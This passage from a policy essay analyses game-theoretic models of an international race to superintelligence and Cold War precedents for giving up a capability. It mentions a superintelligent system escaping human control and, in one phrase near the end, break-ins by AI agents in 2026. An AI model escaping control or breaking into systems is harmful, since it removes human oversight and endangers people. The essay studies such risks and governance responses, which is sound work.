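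More elaborate models produce the same pattern. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They compare two outcomes, racing and restraint. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each player always develops safely or always develops unsafely. Safe development becomes stable once the risk reaches about 52%, and unsafe development stops being stable only above 92%. The thresholds vary widely because they depend on what the players stand to win.

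### Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that states in a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to stop if the other does, as in the situation with a 12% risk either way. They start from two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

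They derive three dangers from these assumptions. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

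This is a strong reply to anyone who describes superintelligence as all-powerful when China has it and manageable when America does. But Katzke and Futerman assume the values in their trust dilemma rather than calculating them. They think a "non-negligible" chance of these dangers is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the worked example, a state would still race at a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is not negligible.

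Katzke and Futerman describe how a government concerned with its survival could choose to race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as at least as bad as losing control, they will build it. Verification could change this decision by lowering the 20% estimate. Katzke and Futerman think a public promise would do much less, because the embarrassment of breaking it is trivial compared with a threat to a state's survival.

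*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, gives an exact condition under which racing is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to build AGI, but a steady country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x.

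A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, in which the outcome is stable if both stay steady or both accelerate, but both countries prefer the outcome in which both stay steady. For instance, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so steadiness can last only if both countries estimate the danger at more than 1.6.

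In this model, mutual acceleration remains stable however great the danger. Both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so a country whose rival is already racing cannot make itself any safer by holding back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts with the race already under way and reaches a bleaker conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, that harm cancels out when each state compares leading with following. Each state then deploys AGI early to avoid coming second, even when it expects deployment to do more harm than good. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which states make this self-defeating choice, and smaller disasters that serve as warnings do not stop them.

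Tan's result would help explain why governments that had begun to warn about loss of control in 2026 still did not pledge to stop. But it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers push each other into skipping safety tests, joining the race adds to the risk, and a state can do better by staying out, as it does in the worked example when the risk rises from 12% to 30%. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. He finds that an agreement to share the winner's gains could end the rush to deploy, because it would make losing less frightening.

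*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives its prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that states value their capability relative to a rival's above safety. This assumption is race framing stated mathematically. The model shows what happens if governments think this way but gives no reason why they must.

### Enmity, unequal rivals and a moratorium

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity",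 so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one case, two teams have full enmity (1), neither knows how capable either team is, and capability varies over the same range as safety. Each team takes half the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Race framing describes something close to full enmity, so this model gives a precise reason to think the framing could be dangerous.

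The risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, because teams that know they are weak or closely matched take fewer safety precautions. When teams have this knowledge, halving the enmity between them lowers the risk only to between 42% and 56%.

In this model, a team at full enmity cannot rate a disaster as worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and one may be ahead. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be any multiple of that.

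Their formulas give conditions under which self-interested states would prefer a moratorium. In one case, two equally capable states think the loser gets nothing and are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Each will pause if the other does, once it thinks losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to win the race. A moratorium is therefore most attractive to states that greatly fear losing control, do not think the winner takes everything, and are unsure that cutting corners would let them win.

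The thresholds differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader will pause whatever its rival does once losing control seems about as bad as winning seems good. The state behind will keep racing until losing control seems about 3.7 times as bad as winning seems good. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake it. This partly supports the argument that a lead improves safety, but only if the leader fears a catastrophe enough to pause.

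In this model, a state that pauses takes full precautions but can still build superintelligence first. The leader in the last example would win about two times in three if it paused while its rival raced. A government that pledged not to build superintelligence would give up that chance, so the thresholds for a pledge are probably higher than the model's thresholds for a pause.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the Bletchley summit. Trump has since revoked that order, and the polls measured the public's fears, not those of officials. The British and Chinese governments' warnings in November 2026 are better evidence for the trend, though neither government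 changed its policy on how capable AI may become. If the model is right, the two governments' fear has grown but has not yet passed the threshold.

### How long an agreement could last

States can watch each other over time and respond, which single-choice models ignore. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Two countries can keep to steady development if each knows that a breach would make the other accelerate permanently, and if steady development leaves them better off in the meantime. Such an agreement is easiest to keep when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, which is also when states would see the least need for one. As AGI gets closer, the gain from one well-timed breach matters more than years of future cooperation.

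Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds another reason why a pause may not last. Both countries go on acquiring chips during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could catch up. In his example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but two years into the pause it would need fewer than six. The other country then has less time to detect the breach and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth.

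With Gan's numbers, an agreement is in both countries' interest for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed values, including a 75% risk of catastrophe from unrestrained development. Even so, a promise to wait until control is reliable has no fixed end, and Gan's model suggests governments would have to keep improving their inspections for as long as the promise lasted.

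Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when competitors can temporarily hide new capabilities, since each can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge of the teams' capabilities is dangerous. But those teams choose once and cannot make or enforce an agreement, so knowing that a rival is close behind only tempts them to hurry. States that can respond to a broken agreement need to be able to detect the breach.

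### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without a pledge, a state might also refrain from building superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage any attempt. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" before it succeeds. Rivals could start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and strike data centres as a last resort.

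Sabotage could deter a state that no promise would influence. In the worked example, a state facing a 5% risk gains 4.5 by racing alone. If sabotage had a 50% chance of stopping the state before any catastrophe and leaving it with a loss of 5, racing alone would be worth 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.25, and the state would do slightly better to refrain.

The threat works only if rivals can detect a project in time and are able to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions for stability and suggests that states could get better at each. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the deterrence proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined a line that states could monitor, and that sabotage might not delay a project enough to make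 the threat credible. Developers could also protect their systems against cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that this would leave missile strikes as the only effective threat, and that a state could start a war by mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance.

Defenders of deterrence reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the danger of conflict comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without their proposal. Katzke and Futerman agree that a bid for superintelligence would invite attack, but they see this as a reason for states to agree not to race. The critics have the stronger case on whether deterrence would be stable, but the defenders are probably right that some states would consider sabotage anyway. A government that does not believe in superintelligence would have no reason to attack a rival's project, so disbelief weakens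 deterrence as well as restraint.

The risk of attack gives the leading state a reason to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive war by convincing adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. A state could make that promise about how it would use powerful AI while continuing to build it. A believable pledge not to build superintelligence would remove the reason for an attack.

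### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state as a single player that decides how fast its AI industry develops. In the United States, competing companies largely make that decision, and they may race even if their government would rather stop. Gan's companion study, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), examines competition between laboratories and cites a model in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. More than two countries may also matter. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

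Domestic politics can change the result even when leaders agree about the danger. In the worked example with a 12% risk either way, mutual restraint is worth 0 and racing alone is worth −3.2. If opponents at home would punish a leader for looking weak, and the leader counts that punishment as −4, restraint becomes worse than racing alone. Leaders on both sides who feared this punishment would race and end up at −12, even if each believed in the danger and trusted the other. None of these models includes the punishment, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can make leaders favour short-term gains over a country's long-term interests.

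Verification is usually partial. Inspectors might count chips accurately and still miss a better algorithm. They might also learn military secrets while checking compliance, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this risk the main reason arms control is rare. Gan includes the expense of monitoring but not this loss of secrecy. Katzke and Futerman expect the loss to be small because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That distinction may be harder to draw than they expect, since some Chinese laboratories pursue AGI research under a policy for spreading ordinary AI.

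Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way. If instead one state thinks the risk is 12% whether one country races or both do, while its rival thinks the risk is only 5% when one country races alone, the rival will race whatever the other state does. The more worried state knows this, so it races too, because its payoff is −12 if it races and −20.8 if it doesn't. One government's lower estimate of the risk is therefore enough to make both race, and the worried state would also race if it wrongly believed that its rival held such an estimate.

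## Earlier cases of states giving up a capability during a rivalry

The formal models depend on guesses about what each state values, but they can be compared with real decisions from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, but they gave up some capabilities.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

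On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. The following February, he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the weapons programme had just "reached fruition" after 25 years of work. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its entire stockpile but continued research on defences.

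The officials who reviewed the US biological weapons programme thought they were giving up little. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they would not stop an advancing army. Wind could carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic could reach the attacker's own troops. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, added that germ weapons were cheap, so by perfecting them the United States would be showing poorer countries how to threaten it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability but lost the argument.

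Nixon also said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", a reason that resembles the case against superintelligence. He gave up a working weapon during the Cold War partly because its users might not be able to control it.

Being the first to renounce biological weapons had very few drawbacks for Nixon. Americans were already angry about chemical and biological weapons, especially after a nerve gas test in Utah in 1968 apparently killed thousands of sheep. He kept the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Other governments praised the decision, and it helped a British proposal for a treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons,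 opened for signature in April 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then secretly expanded their programme, much of it in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

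Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said he believed this until he toured American sites in 1991. The FBI may have encouraged this mistaken belief. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, it had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Nixon could not fully control his own government, and in 1975 the Senate learned that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite his order.

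The United States was better off without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so Soviet cheating did not make Nixon's decision a mistake. Few officials think the same of superintelligence. If a rival secretly built it, a state that had kept its promise not to build it might lose its independence, or everyone might lose control of the system.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

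Nuclear weapons were worth much more to the states that had them. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. As Gosling explains in *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch added penalties, which no country could veto, for offences such as illegally owning atomic bombs.

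In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American offer to give up the US monopoly on atomic weapons, but only after a system of international control was working. Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. About two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

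The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's files to show how his government responded. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspections. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and there is little sign that he meant to stop it. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his.

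On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons and that removing any one of them would not have saved it. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had for the plan. Some officials had supported international control cynically from the start. Even so, they point out that a proposal that would normally have seemed extreme became official policy in the only country with nuclear weapons.

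Neither side gave anything up, so the case cannot show what would have happened to a state that did. But it does show that Moscow saw the American offer of restraint as a trap rather than a sign of weakness. Beijing now regards some calls to slow down in much the same way.

### Why a rival may disbelieve a promise

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information to what they already believe, so an official who thinks a rival is aggressive may see even a generous offer as a trick. Leaders also tend to think a rival's government is more united and calculating than it is. An American who treats a speech by the head of Alibaba as Beijing's plan may be making this mistake. Because leaders know they mean no harm, they often assume the rival knows it too and interpret a fearful response as hostility,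 which worsens the security dilemma.

Jervis thought that some rivals were dangerous. Concessions may encourage a state set on expansion to demand more, while threats will make a frightened state more afraid. A government has to decide which kind of rival it faces, often from evidence that fits both.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) mainly concerns how states make threats believable, but its reasoning also applies to promises. If a promise requires no sacrifice, a state that plans to break it can make it as easily as one that plans to keep it, so a rival learns almost nothing from it. To change a rival's mind, a sincere state has to do something that an insincere one would be unwilling to do. It can accept a loss immediately, which Fearon calls sinking costs, or arrange to suffer one later if it breaks its word, which he calls tying hands.

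A government could accept a loss up front by leaving a large share of its AI chips idle. It could make a later reversal harder by passing a law against superintelligence and admitting foreign inspectors, who would expose any breach. Either step would be much more convincing to a rival than a speech. But officials would resist these steps because of the same sacrifices that make them convincing. Andrew Kydd, who applied this reasoning to trust between states, suggested looking for intermediate gestures, large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make them but small enough that a trustworthy state could survive if its rival took advantage.

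Even a sincere pledge may not last, because a later government may want something different. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, so the Chinese government would have reason to doubt that one president's pledge would bind the next.

Rendall and colleagues suggest reassuring a rival in a way that requires less sacrifice. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could similarly share its alignment research. By Fearon's reasoning, this would prove little about the country's intentions, because it would be sacrificing so little. But sharing the research would be useful even if the rival suspected the motive, because no state wants another to lose control of a superintelligent system.

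### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit that October. American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

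Khrushchev was bluffing about Soviet missiles, and the United States was ahead. In September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think the true number was about four.

President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy planes. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal what they had found. He approved more missiles but resisted the much larger programme that his critics wanted. This restraint did little harm to the United States' position abroad, since the Soviet Union was not ahead, but Democrats accused him of letting the country fall behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. A leader who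 holds back while the public believes there is a race can therefore look weak to voters, even if he is right about the rival.

In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House promptly disowned the remark. The administration kept expanding its forces even though it had learned there was no gap, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then it had other reasons for wanting them, including that it wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack. Many historians think the American lead was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

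The missile gap suggests that better information about China may not change American policy quickly, and such information is harder to get about AI models than about missiles. The case does not prove that claims about a Chinese race to superintelligence are false, since the Soviet Union was a real rival and later built well over a thousand intercontinental missiles.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

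The United States and China have already agreed on one limit to AI. At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter noted that China had recently declined to join a similar declaration in Seoul. Sullivan would not say why China had changed its position.

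Neither president gave up anything he was known to want. Sullivan did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and few leaders would want a machine to make their most important decision. However, Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might be drawn to something like it.

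States also give up little by making the promise, because nobody can check whether they keep it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* found in July 2026 that the five recognised nuclear powers, along with India and Pakistan, had all endorsed some form of human control. They had not agreed on definitions, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds little clarity about what terms such as "meaningful human control" mean.

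Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas American policy also requires human involvement in "informing and executing" that decision. Their wording would let an AI system detect an apparent attack, judge how reliable the warning was and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the principle of human control necessary but "woefully insufficient".

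The commitment has lasted, although Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance Trump would keep to it. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed America's own policy of human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had gone on to discuss military decisions more generally. Neither Biden nor Trump seems to have suffered politically. Two rival powers can evidently state a shared limit on AI, at least when the limit matches what each already intends to do.

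### Why the nuclear danger did not lead to common control

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall asks why states did not unite to get rid of a weapon that might destroy civilisation. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all of humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Rendall gives two answers in a summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

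When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Truman was only half persuaded that it required international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving it up. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies, alliances and defence plans depended on nuclear weapons. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which people come to understand a technology's effects only after it has become hard to control.

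Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, though any that occurred would be far worse. Leaders and citizens enjoy the benefit now, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Disaster seems unlikely in any one year, so each government can leave the problem to the next. Surveys in the United States and Russia found that many people thought a nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems.

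The nuclear powers limited testing, discouraged other states from building bombs and cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. But the United States and Russia gave up only the weapons they could most easily spare and kept enough to destroy each other.

Rendall's account suggests that a government might refuse to restrain AI at first because it doubts the danger, and later for strategic reasons. By the time it is convinced of the danger, its economy and armed forces may depend on the technology. Burnham's warning about self-improving AI came after companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres.

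### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

Officials can hope for much more from superintelligence than from germ weapons, including economic growth and new medicines as well as military power. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons is therefore a poor guide for a government that expects to control superintelligence. It is a better guide for a government that concludes nobody could control it, because a system that escaped would do its owner more harm than good.

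Nixon was also closing a government programme, so he could order the army to stop, and there were no shareholders to object. A president who wanted private AI companies to stop would probably need new legislation and would face opposition from their investors. The early nuclear industry was also a simpler case than AI, because governments owned it and its commercial value was still unclear.

The biggest difficulty may be deciding what to renounce. Inspectors can look for the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, but biology is harder because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore depends partly on the purpose of the work, which helped Soviet institutes pass as civilian. Purpose would not be an adequate test for superintelligence, because a company could build a dangerous system while trying to make a useful one, and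 might not recognise what it had built until after training.

Rendall quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence. They imagine companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top one. A state could avoid it only by stopping while the next rung might still be safe, and giving up the money it would bring.

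Governments in 1946 had also seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and they still failed to agree. Officials considering superintelligence have seen only smaller incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers should have more room to bargain than Truman and Stalin did, because they know more about each other and their interests are less completely opposed.
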